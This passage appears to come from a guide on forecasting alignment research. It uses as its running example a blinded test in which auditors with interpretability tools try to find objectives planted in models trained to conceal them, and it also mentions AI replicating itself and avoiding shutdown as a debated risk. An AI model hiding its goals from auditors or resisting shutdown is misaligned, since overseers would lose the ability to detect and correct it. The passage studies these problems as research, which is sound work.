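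The last rule in the table matters because 20 models is a small sample. With 20 planted and 20 clean models, auditors need at least 18 finds and at most one false alarm. If each result is independent, a tool that finds 80% of planted objectives on average would still reach 18 about 21% of the time. If five teams each tried such a tool, there would be a 68% chance that at least one reached 18. A good tool could also fail. One that finds 95% of objectives and raises false alarms on 5% of clean models should pass, but would do so only about 68% of the time. With 100 models of each kind, that tool would pass about 96% of the time, and the 80% tool would reach the required number of finds less than 1% of the time. Organisers should therefore use more than the minimum number of models if they can.

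If nobody runs a suitable test by the deadline, the question resolves "no". An expert's answer therefore combines two judgements:

P(yes) = P(someone runs the test) × P(auditors pass, given a test).

One expert might answer 10% because they see a 40% chance that the test will be run and a 25% chance that the tools will pass if it is. Another might reach the same answer from chances of 15% and 67%. The second expert is much more optimistic about the tools, and a funder who shared that view could raise the chance of a "yes" by paying for the test. Interviewers should ask for both probabilities.

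A "yes" would show that researchers had gained the important ability to find a bad objective, but they might still be unable to remove it, so alignment would not necessarily be solved. The test conditions are also probably somewhat easier than the real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that deliberate, narrow training may leave clearer traces than misalignment that develops more diffusely.

### Five milestones on the way

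A single question that resolves at the end of 2028 gives no feedback until then. A milestone ladder, a series of increasingly difficult results that can each be checked separately, can show progress sooner. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, tried something related in 2024 when he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on one interpretability method.

Each step in the ladder below keeps the earlier requirements and adds one. All the steps involve at least 20 planted models and use the rules above for planting, finding and tools. The last column gives a hypothetical expert's probability that each result will happen by the end of 2028.

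| Step | Added requirement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors find at least 50% of planted objectives, in models of any size | 80% |
| 2 | The test is blinded, with false alarms on fewer than 10% of at least 20 clean models | 60% |
| 3 | Auditors find at least 75% | 36% |
| 4 | An outside organisation runs the test | 27% |
| 5 | The models are frontier-scale | 16% |
| Example question | Auditors find at least 90% | 10% |

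None of the tests described above met even step 1. AuditBench's best score was above 50%, but the auditor had ten guesses and did not use interpretability tools.

Any test that passes one step also passes those below it, so the probabilities should not rise as the steps get harder. If an expert gives 20% to step 4 and 25% to step 5, the interviewer can point out the mistake during the interview. The ladder also shows how much an early success should change the forecast. If auditors reach step 3, the probability for the example question rises from 10% to about 28% (10 ÷ 36), and further if they reach it well before the deadline. If they still haven't reached step 1 by the end of 2027, the 10% should fall substantially.

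Scalable oversight needs a different measure, one that shows how much a method improves people's judgements. A study from August 2026 by Anthropic measured how well methods corrected alignment failures by "safety headroom closed", the fraction of the gap between baseline and perfect performance that a method closes. An oversight question could borrow this:

> Will an oversight method pass a blinded outside test by the end of 2028? In the test, supervisors check at least 200 pieces of work by a frontier-scale AI system, half of which contain deliberate errors. The method passes if supervisors using it close at least 80% of the gap between their unaided accuracy and perfect accuracy.

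If supervisors are right 60% of the time unaided and 90% with help, they have closed 75% of the gap to perfect accuracy and narrowly fail. Because half of the work is sound, a supervisor who rejects everything scores only 50%. The organisers would need problems whose answers they know but the supervisors could not work out, such as specialist problems given to people from other fields. They should also set a minimum for unaided accuracy, since supervisors who start out worse than chance can close most of the gap more easily.

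### Early by date or early by capability

An expert may take "early" success to mean success before a certain year or before AI systems become dangerous. Metaculus has a question of the second kind, on whether researchers will solve the control problem before the creation of "weak" AGI. In October 2024 the forecast was 1%. That forecast could rise without any good news about safety research if forecasters came to expect weak AGI later.

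Suppose Experts J and K both give a 30% chance that auditors will pass the example test before AI systems can do month-long research projects unaided, but J expects such systems in 2035 and K in 2028. K is far more optimistic about the speed of interpretability research, even though both gave the same probability. An organiser can separate beliefs about interpretability from beliefs about when such systems will arrive by asking for a conditional forecast, a probability given that some other stated event happens. For example, the organiser could ask how likely auditors are to have already passed the test if AI systems first complete such projects in 2029.

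Metaculus offers conditional forecasts as pairs, with one probability if the condition holds and another if it does not. In Metaculus' *OpenAI solves alignment before June 30 2027?* (2023), the condition was that Sam Altman would be OpenAI's next permanent chief executive. Only one of the two probabilities can be scored, depending on whether the condition is met. Even if both were accurate, they would not show that the choice of leader changed the outcome, because the worlds in which Altman returned might have differed in other ways. Forecasts conditional on more funding have the same problem, since a large increase might happen only after a frightening incident.

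METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional forecasts in a 2025 pilot with 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of forecasting on general questions. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed. The organisers defined this as any two-year period before 2029 seeing as large a relative increase in "effective compute", a combined measure of computing power and better algorithms, as the six years from 2018 to 2024. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge how very different models compared on that measure. Some participants' explanations still suggested that they had understood the terms differently.

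The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants assumed that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. Assuming instead that AI systems scored above human level on a set of day-long research tasks made little difference, since many participants already expected that.

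Conditional answers also help check whether a participant's estimates are consistent. Someone who gives 8% overall and 18% under a condition can consistently think the condition is at most 44% likely (8 ÷ 18). Someone who gives 20% and 20.5% must either be almost certain that the condition will hold or think it barely matters. This arithmetic should hold for each participant's answers, but not necessarily for group medians. With only 18 participants, the pilot is better evidence that the method is workable than that the forecasts are right.

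### Choosing questions that would change minds

A question with perfect rules is still useless if its answer wouldn't change anyone's plans. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for more useful questions through an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. Eleven participants were concerned about AI risk and eleven were sceptical. They searched for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs about an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 as much as possible.

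The two groups barely converged, with the concerned group's median falling from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rising from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown, but the participants' answers implied that settling it would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. The institute noted that this is partly to be expected, since people who knew of a question that would settle their argument would probably already disagree less.

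The concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The example question would therefore probably do more to inform people who already fund alignment work than to persuade those who doubt the danger.

An organiser can estimate in advance how much a question would move someone. If the person thinks a "yes" has probability *q*, and would give some larger success a probability of *P*₁ after a "yes" and *P*₀ after a "no", then

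expected size of the change = 2*q*(1 − *q*) × |*P*₁ − *P*₀|.

Suppose a funder thinks the example question has a 10% chance of resolving "yes", and would put the chance of solving alignment by 2040 at 60% after a "yes" and 25% after a "no". On average, the answer would change the funder's estimate by 6.3 percentage points. An easier milestone with a 50% chance might move the estimate only to 35% after a "yes" or 22% after a "no", but the average change would be slightly larger, at 6.5 points, and the answer would probably come sooner. The harder question is still the better one for testing the optimistic tail, because only a "yes" to that question would raise the estimate to 60%.

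## Interviewing one expert about the best case

A researcher who hears the example question for the first time may answer "maybe 10%" after five seconds' thought. In a structured interview, she reviews the evidence, commits to a range and defends it before giving a single number. Most of the procedure comes from two protocols, SHELF and IDEA. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a set of templates that a facilitator uses to take a group from private judgements to an agreed distribution. It needs "only trivial modification" for a single expert, according to its website. IDEA, short for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate", is popular in ecology. According to Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018), experts clarify the question, give private estimates, compare them with other people's, and then discuss and revise them. Soares, Colson and colleagues compared these two protocols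 and three others for healthcare decisions in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, and did not choose one as the best.

Researchers have tested the techniques in this section on temperatures, disease rates and football scores. Some AI risk studies now use them to estimate harms, but applying them to research breakthroughs is an extrapolation.

This example uses a hypothetical interpretability researcher, Expert L. The interviewer tells her to assume that someone runs the blinded outside test in 2028, so that her view of the tools stays separate from her view of whether the test will happen. She then has to estimate the share of planted objectives that auditors will find while keeping false alarms below 10%.

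### The interview in order

| Stage | What the interviewer asks or does |
|---|---|
| Practice | Asks for ranges on a few questions with known answers, then reveals the answers |
| Evidence | Goes through a short dossier and asks what is missing |
| Ends | "What is the lowest share you could realistically see? And the highest?" |
| Reasons | "What would have to happen for the result to be that low? And that high?" |
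| Probabilities | "What is your best estimate? How likely is a result inside your range? How likely is 90% or more?" |
| Checks | Compares the answers with each other and with a step-by-step estimate |
| Revision | Asks for final answers after a break |

Practice comes first because many experts have never expressed their beliefs in this form. O'Hagan (2019) recounts in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that when the European Food Safety Authority first ran an elicitation by email, the answers showed that the experts had either not read the written instructions or not understood them. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, suggest mixing practice questions from the expert's own field with questions on neutral topics such as sport or weather. They add that training is justified as good practice, and that nobody has rigorously measured how much it improves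 judgements.

The dossier counters the availability heuristic, people's tendency to think an event likely if examples come easily to mind. O'Hagan warns that experts lean on recent evidence and their own work. If Expert L has spent a year on a tool that works well, she needs to review tests in which tools failed, so her dossier would include AuditBench, where interpretability tools made auditors slightly worse on the hardest models. A researcher who has spent the year watching tools fail needs to review the successes just as much.

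Interviewers ask for the ends of the range before the best estimate because people who start from a best estimate may adjust too little from it, an error known as anchoring. The evidence for this order is thin. Hanea and colleagues find it intuitively sensible that asking for bounds improves the best estimate of a one-off event's probability, but say this hasn't been tested enough. In online experiments with members of the public, the order has made little difference to how wide people's ranges are or how often they contain the truth. But asking for the ends first takes no extra effort, and this interview is mainly about the upper end.

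There is better evidence that numbers supplied by the interviewer can bias an expert's estimates. O'Hagan asked people on his training courses how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely it was that it had counted more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. The example question includes a 90% pass mark, which could raise Expert L's whole range, so it is safer to describe the test without the pass mark and record her range before mentioning 90%.

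In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating malware without AI. They then asked how likely the group would be to succeed with the help of AI models of increasing ability. For the models of the time, the experts estimated 30–35%. The shared baseline made the answers easier to compare, but it may also have kept them close to 25%.

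The same pilot used a careful format that took only 15 minutes for each of five levels of ability. Experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write a private estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. Murray and colleagues still had to discard two experts' answers because conversations after the workshop confirmed that those experts had misread the question. Asking Expert L to restate the question in her own words would catch a misreading sooner.

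After Expert L gives a range of 30% to 70%, the interviewer uses a challenge from SHELF and asks her to imagine hearing that the true result was 75%. If she would think the report must be wrong, her range is wide enough. She says she would be only mildly surprised, so a SHELF facilitator would ask her to widen the range until results outside it seemed implausible. An interviewer following IDEA can keep the range and ask how confident she is that it contains the true result.

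### Asking for a share or for a probability

Interviewers can ask about the same tail in two ways. In a fixed-probability question, the interviewer names a probability and the expert supplies the value, as in "What share is so high that auditors have only a one-in-ten chance of reaching it?" In a fixed-value question, the interviewer names a value and the expert supplies the probability, as in "How likely are auditors to find at least 90%?"

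In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) compared fixing the probability with fixing the value. For the fixed-probability method, they used a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector whose size shows the probability. The fixed-value method did slightly but consistently better. Participants using it contradicted themselves less, and their estimates were more accurate and more precise. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

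Extreme probabilities may be especially hard to use as a starting point. O'Hagan asked another group of course participants to play a taxi driver planning a trip to the airport, which takes 33 minutes in usual traffic according to Google Maps. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but the experiment did concern a tail, and the participants seem to have treated 95% as meaning "very likely". An expert asked for her best 10% might give the same answer for her best 2%.

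One solution is to avoid asking about extreme probabilities. The UK government's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* covers four techniques for single experts. In two of them, bisection and tertiles, the expert divides the possible values into equally likely parts. SHELF's guidance also favours this approach. But the approach describes only the middle of the expert's probability distribution. SHELF's software fits a standard curve to the median and quartiles, the values that cut the probability into four equal parts, and ignores the lower and upper limits the expert gave. The size of the optimistic tail therefore depends largely on which curve the software selects.

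*More-Or-Less Elicitation* avoids direct estimates in a different way. A person makes a series of relative choices on a computer, and the program works out which values are still consistent with those choices. In four experiments, including one on forecasting, the method greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight methods that relied on direct estimates. But it produces a range and a best guess, so a funder who wants to know the chance of a result of 90% or more would still have to ask the expert directly.

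A fixed-value question is therefore the best choice for the pass mark. It can anchor the expert's answer, but the interviewer can limit this by first asking for her own range and then asking about several values, such as 60%, 75% and 90%.

### The four-step interval

In the common three-point format, the organiser sets a confidence level, and the expert gives a best guess and a range from low to high that she believes contains the truth with that confidence. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, studied a four-step version in which the expert chooses the range and then says how confident she is that it contains the truth. This should help, because judging a range seems to be easier than producing one for a set confidence level. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) note in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*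 that people who try to produce 90% ranges make them too narrow, but other people who look at those ranges report less than 90% confidence in them.

Unusually for this literature, the participants were experts answering questions in their own fields. Two groups of epidemiologists and public health specialists, 21 and 24 people, predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time, which Speirs-Bridge and colleagues describe as a substantial improvement on earlier studies. In the two studies relevant to the comparison with the three-point format, the four-step format reduced overconfidence by about 0.61 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval was 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or close to zero.

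Like most tests of interview techniques, this one used ordinary ranges and counted how often the truth fell inside them. A technique can pass such a test even if every miss is on the same side. For example, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth exactly 90% of the time might give a 5% chance to very good results that happen 10% of the time, or never.

Expert L gives a best estimate of 50%, a range of 30% to 70%, and 60% confidence in that range. To compare her with other experts, users of IDEA convert every range to the same confidence by stretching it in proportion:

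new upper end = best estimate + (old upper end − best estimate) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence).

For a 90% range, the new upper end is 50 + 20 × (90 ÷ 60) = 80 and the new lower end is 50 − 20 × (90 ÷ 60) = 20, so the range is 20% to 80%.

The interviewer now mentions the pass mark for the first time, and Expert L says there is a 10% chance that auditors will find 90% or more. That conflicts with her stretched 90% range, which runs from 20% to 80%. A 90% range normally leaves a 5% chance at each end, so the chance of any result above 80% would be only 5%. Even if she put the whole remaining 10% above the range, she would have to rule out every result below 20% and every result between 80% and 90%.

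The mistake is stretching Expert L's range proportionally. There is no particular reason to think the result describes her belief, and the method can even produce impossible values. An expert with a best estimate of 75%, an upper end of 95% and 60% confidence would get a new upper end of 105%. If Expert L's belief followed a bell curve, her 90% range would be about 11% to 89%, but the curve would also put only 4.6% above the pass mark, less than half the probability she gave.

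Her own answers do not conflict, because she left a 40% probability outside her original range. When the interviewer asks how she would divide that 40%, she puts 20% on results below 30%, 10% on results between 70% and 90%, and 10% on results above 90%. This makes a result above 90% as likely as one between 70% and 90%, even though the second range is twice as wide. That is an odd distribution, and the interviewer should ask whether she means it.

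She does, because she has two futures in mind. In one, tools improve gradually and auditors find around half of the objectives. In the other, somebody builds a tool that reads objectives directly and would probably find nearly all of them. SHELF has an extension for beliefs like this, in which the expert first gives a probability for each possible future and then a separate distribution for each. Expert L gives the second future a 15% chance. She thinks auditors would pass 60% of the time in that future and 1% of the time in the first, so her overall chance is 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.01, or about 10%. The interviewer discards the stretched range and asks her for a 90% range directly, and she gives 15% to 95%.

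### A probability for every bin

An expert can divide all the possible results into bins and give each a probability, instead of choosing the ends of a range. Haran and colleagues called their version SPIES, for Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, and tested it in three experiments. They added up each person's most probable bins until the total reached 90%, then compared the resulting range with ranges that people gave directly.

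| Participants and task | Direct 90% ranges containing the truth | SPIES ranges containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 103 Pittsburgh residents, local temperature a month ahead | 74% | 88% |
| 116 online participants, Washington temperature a month ahead | 29% | 74% |
| 334 people in Pittsburgh, years when US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

The first group also answered two fixed-probability questions, giving one temperature they were 95% sure the true one would exceed and another they were 95% sure it would stay below. These ranges were about as wide as the SPIES ranges but contained the true temperature only 74% of the time. The experiment on presidents is the most relevant to tails because some true answers lay near the ends of the scale, but the researchers scored whole ranges and did not check the probabilities in the end bins.

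Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that people spread probability across the bins because the bins were there. They ran ten preregistered experiments in which participants predicted American football and basketball results or other people's preferences. Some participants first filled in every bin, and then all of them rated their confidence in their best guess in the same way. Filling in the bins usually made people more confident. In the last two experiments, it raised the chance they gave themselves of being close to the right answer by about five percentage points.

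Those two experiments also supported the original suspicion. Some participants first marked which results they thought possible and then filled in the bins. More than 60% of them put probability on results they had not marked.

The two sets of findings are compatible. People can put most of their probability near their best guess, feel reassured by seeing it there, and still put a little in bins they do not believe in. This widens their ranges, and Haran and colleagues showed that wider ranges contain the truth more often. For an optimistic tail, though, that little bit of probability could be a large part of the answer. Neither team tested experts, so it is unclear how strongly either effect would apply to Expert L.

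The number of bins also matters. O'Hagan asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. One group had a single bottom bin for fewer than 60 medals and gave it an average probability of 7.7%. The other group had that range split into two bins and gave them 10.4% in total. The sample was again small, but the range was a tail, and the group with two bins gave it a probability about a third higher. For the same reason, Expert L might give "90% or more" a higher probability if an interviewer split it into two bins.

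Bins are therefore more useful as a check than as the main method. Expert L can fill them in after she has answered the fixed-value question, with one bin for everything above the pass mark. If she puts 10% there, the answers agree. If she puts 15%, or puts 2% on results she earlier called impossible, the interviewer can ask what she had in mind.

### Explaining a success that has not happened

The interviewer can also ask Expert L to imagine that it is January 2029 and auditors have found 93% of the objectives, and then to explain how they did it. This exercise is a longer version of SHELF's challenge, and is meant to uncover routes to success that she would otherwise overlook.

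Some indirect evidence supports this. Haran and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people chose one of two answers and became less confident in it after considering evidence for the other. But reminding people that other outcomes exist does not seem to be enough. When Hu and Simmons had participants mark every result they thought possible, confidence did not consistently fall. In exploratory follow-ups, many of the people who became less confident after filling in the bins said they had noticed outcomes they had not considered before. An explanation should therefore help if it turns up something the expert finds plausible. None of these researchers tested whether people who explain a rare success then estimate its probability accurately.

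A detailed success story can seem more likely than it is. Suppose Expert L describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English, a developer that opens its newest models to the tool's builders, and a government institute that runs the test with weeks to spare. These details make the success easier to picture, which can make it feel more likely through the availability heuristic. But all of them have to happen, so the full story must be less likely than any one of them.

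If her answer rises from 10% to 25% after ten minutes of this, the interviewer should ask which fact changed her mind. She may have remembered a promising result that the dossier left out, which would be a good reason to raise her estimate. If she can't name anything, her first answer is probably better. She should also explain a failing result of 15% in as much detail, so that failure is as easy to picture as success.

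### Breaking success into steps

A story is easier to check when the expert gives each part a probability. Expert L divides her route into four steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| Developers give tool builders enough access to frontier models by the end of 2027 | 50% |
| Planted objectives leave readable traces inside models trained not to confess | 40% |
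| The traces are similar enough across models for a tool to work on one its builders have never seen | 50% |
| The translation tool turns the traces into specific objectives well enough to pass | 60% |

The chance of success by this route is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 6%, which is below her original 10% and well below the 25% she gave after telling the story. But the translation tool is only one route. If she knows of two other kinds of tool that are equally likely to succeed, and the three routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.94³, or about 17%.

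However, the routes are not independent, because the first three steps concern the models and the developers and are the same for every tool. The chance that all three steps happen is 10% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). If they do, and each of the three tools then has a separate 60% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. The combined chance is about 9.4%, close to her direct answer. She also learns from the calculation that a fourth tool would add almost nothing, while better access to frontier models could add a lot.

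AI risk researchers already use this kind of decomposition. In the malware pilot, creating the malware was one of six components of a cyberattack, and the experts estimated the chance that the attackers would succeed at it, assuming they had completed the earlier ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to whole scenarios. Experts following IDEA give a most likely value and a range for each part, and a computer draws thousands of random combinations to produce a distribution for the total harm. A similar model of research success would show how the uncertainties about each step combine, although any mistake in the choice of steps would carry over into the results.

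Too many steps make success look less likely than it is. Suppose the interviewer splits each of Expert L's four steps in two. To reach the same 6%, she would have to give the eight smaller steps about 70% each. If she cautiously says 60% each time, her overall estimate drops to 1.7%, though she has learned nothing new about interpretability. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. In a fragment of an argument that an AI system is safe from cyber misuse, each of the seven components needed 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall. At 98% each, overall confidence would be 87%. They caution that their result assumes independent claims that must all be true, and that several separate arguments for the same claim might help.

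Experts can also forget that each estimate assumes the earlier steps succeeded. Expert L gives the third step 50% on the assumption that readable traces exist. If she forgets this and also considers cases with no traces to compare, she might say 30%, and the total would fall from 6% to 3.6%. Success at an early step often raises the probability of later ones, so the interviewer should repeat the condition each time: "Builders have access, and the traces are there. Now how likely is it?"

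The other common omission is a route that nobody has thought of. In a well-known experiment that O'Hagan describes, people estimated why a car might fail to start. One group saw seven categories of cause. The other saw three of those categories, plus "all other problems", and gave the three higher probabilities than the first group did. The second group gave too little weight to the causes missing from its list. Expert L's three tools are a similar list, so the interviewer should ask separately about "some other method" and ask her for examples before she gives a number. But a long list of named routes can lead an expert to assign them more probability than the evidence supports.

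Four or five steps are probably enough. The product should be a check on the direct estimate, not automatically replace it. When the two differ, the expert should work out which is wrong.

### Comparing a small chance with familiar ones

Many people have little intuition for the difference between 3% and 10%, although a funder might support a project with a 10% chance of success but reject it at 3%. Comparing these figures with familiar chances can help. The chance of throwing a double six with two dice is just under 3%, that of getting four heads in a row is about 6%, and that of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten is 10%.

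The interviewer offers Expert L an imaginary prize, which she can win by betting either on the auditors passing or on drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. She chooses the ball, so her probability that the auditors pass is below 10%. When the bag holds twelve balls, a chance of about 8.3%, she prefers the auditors. Her probability is therefore around 9%, close to the 9.4% from her steps.

The comparison works on the same principle as the probability wheel, which did slightly worse than fixed values when Abbas and colleagues tested it. They used the wheel to estimate whole distributions, though, not to refine a small probability someone had already given. There seems to be no good evidence on whether such comparisons make estimates this small more accurate. Their main use is to expose an answer that the expert would not act on.

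For much smaller chances, changing the units can help. The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one in 114,155 aircraft years. That is easier to picture, but how rare the failure seems still depends on the unit. With 10,000 aircraft always in the air, the same rate would mean one failure about every eleven years. An expert who puts 0.1% on a breakthrough should see that chance expressed in more than one way before she settles on it.

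### The final answer

In the last stage, the expert makes a second private estimate, preferably after a night's sleep. According to Hanea and colleagues, experts who use IDEA tend to stay close to their first answers unless they hear a good reason to change them. Other experts provide those reasons in a group, but in a single interview the interviewer has to provide them. The interviewer should argue against the pessimistic end as hard as against the optimistic one.

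Expert L lowers her estimate from 10% to 9% and adds that it could be anything from 3% to 20%. For a one-off event like this, Hanea and colleagues advise using probability bounds to prompt further thought and putting only the best estimate into later calculations. The interviewer therefore records 9% and keeps the bounds with Expert L's reasons.

Expert L's estimates so far assume that someone runs the test. She thinks there is a 60% chance of that, so her probability that the example question resolves "yes" is 0.60 × 0.09, or about 5%. The record should contain both factors, her first and final answers, her four steps and her reasons for each end, so that if developers refuse to open their models in 2027, readers can see which number to change.

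## Choosing a panel and combining its answers

Expert L's 9% is one person's answer, and she builds the kind of tool she is judging. A funder would want other opinions and would then have to base one decision on answers that may differ by a factor of forty.

Researchers who build interpretability tools know things nobody has published, including which methods failed. They also have the most at stake, and people tend to be over-optimistic about their own projects. Other safety researchers can follow the technical argument, though they may be competing for the same grants. For the example question, the most useful of them are probably those who train models to hide objectives. They know how hard the targets will be, and their work looks better if the auditors fail, so their bias may be the opposite of Expert L's.

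General forecasters with good records usually have no stake in the answer and are used to probabilities, but they may never have heard of the tools. AI forecasting systems are cheap enough to run on hundreds of versions of a question. How much weight each group deserves depends partly on whether anyone can predict research results at all.

### Who can predict research results

AI researchers did poorly on the most direct test of their judgment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics, including alignment. The specialists read descriptions of two competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and judged which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The descriptions left out the results. The specialists spent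 about nine minutes on each pair.

| Who predicted | Correct on 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experts on the topic | 48.9% |
| Best single expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1, trained further on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search papers | 64.4% |

The majority vote did no better than chance. The best experts seem to have done better, but Wen and colleagues picked them after seeing the results. If five people guessed by tossing coins on about nine pairs per topic, the top scorers on each topic would average about 69%. The test was small and deliberately hard, so it doesn't show that experts have no skill. The 95% interval for the majority vote's accuracy runs from roughly 35% to 63%, and the AI system got only seven more pairs right than the majority vote did.

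The system's 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence that past results contain useful patterns. It was also right on 21 of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. That slightly understates its performance, because a model had to give the same answer with the ideas in either order, and one that guessed independently each time would score 25%.

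*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) later reported 77.1% for a much smaller model, against 61.1% for GPT-5. But its main training and test sets covered the same years, so that score does not show that the model can predict future research.

Knowing which option will win gives little information about how large its success will be. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five newer models to predict how much each of 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs would alter the program's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49).

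Bansal and colleagues' results give a funder no reason to scale up a model's forecast of a big success, although they conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When they fitted a line to Opus 5.5's predictions, the predicted change rose by only 0.61 for each unit of actual change, and the other models' lines were flatter. But the predictions of any sensibly cautious forecaster with imperfect information would follow a line like this. A funder has a prediction and wants to know the result, so the relevant line is the one that estimates actual change from predicted change. For Opus 5.5, its slope is R² ÷ 0.61, or about 0.80, which means that real changes were on average about a fifth smaller than predicted. The slope is also below 1 for each of the other models.

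Choosing good experiments is a related skill, and AI may already be better at it than people. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 24 human experts and 20 models directed experiments on eight research tasks. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In a separate test, which no humans took, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments and closed about half of the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random variation. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and all of the humans' by novelty. None contained a component that was new to the literature, so the results are little evidence of who can foresee a breakthrough.

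The best argument for keeping human experts on the panel is that, in a study of the natural sciences, they knew better than language models which of their answers to trust. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts and 15 models to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts were right about 20% of the time and the models 14–26%. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. Newer models may be better at judging which results they can predict. An organiser can still ask each panellist how predictable the result is, and be wary of a confident probability from someone who answers "hardly at all".

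### AI forecasters in late 2026

The best AI systems are now about as good as the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human answers dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. It added that databases could settle many of the questions, and that the AI systems might be copying prices from prediction markets.

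A newer comparison with up-to-date human forecasts gave a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Adding forecasters to a pool can therefore make it much worse if most of them are weak, and this presumably applies to people too.

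These contests mostly involve events a few months away. In the spring round, Metaculus scored 297 questions about events between January and May 2026. But the example question resolves at the end of 2028. Both human and AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress.

AI systems are also weak on conditional questions, which is a serious problem here because Expert L's 9% assumes that someone runs the test. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. A new test is due in a few months.

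FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* forecasts both branches of a condition together so that they remain consistent, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

### Language models as substitute experts

Some researchers ask a language model to play the part of an expert. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated experts with nine human ones. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the humans, but often gave much lower estimates of how much AI would help when the question was about a quantity, such as the number of attackers. Their estimates were also less uncertain, especially for more capable AI.

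The main argument for using simulated experts as substitutes is scale. Nine cybersecurity experts covered one attack scenario, while the simulated experts covered all nine in the study. A simulated panel could also answer the example question under dozens of assumptions about funding and access, which no busy researcher would do.

The main objection is that simulated experts can closely match human experts and still be inaccurate, particularly if the humans are guessing too. Simulated experts also tend to make the same mistakes, because the same model plays all of them. If the errors of ten simulated experts have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their estimates removes only as much error as averaging those of 1.2 independent experts would (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8)). Ten similar answers would look like a consensus but contain little more information than one. If simulated experts are less uncertain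 than real ones, they will probably also put too little probability in the optimistic tail.

AI systems' answers are more useful when reported separately than when combined with the panel's. Organisers should use systems from more than one developer, because a question may concern a developer's own research.

### Combining three probabilities

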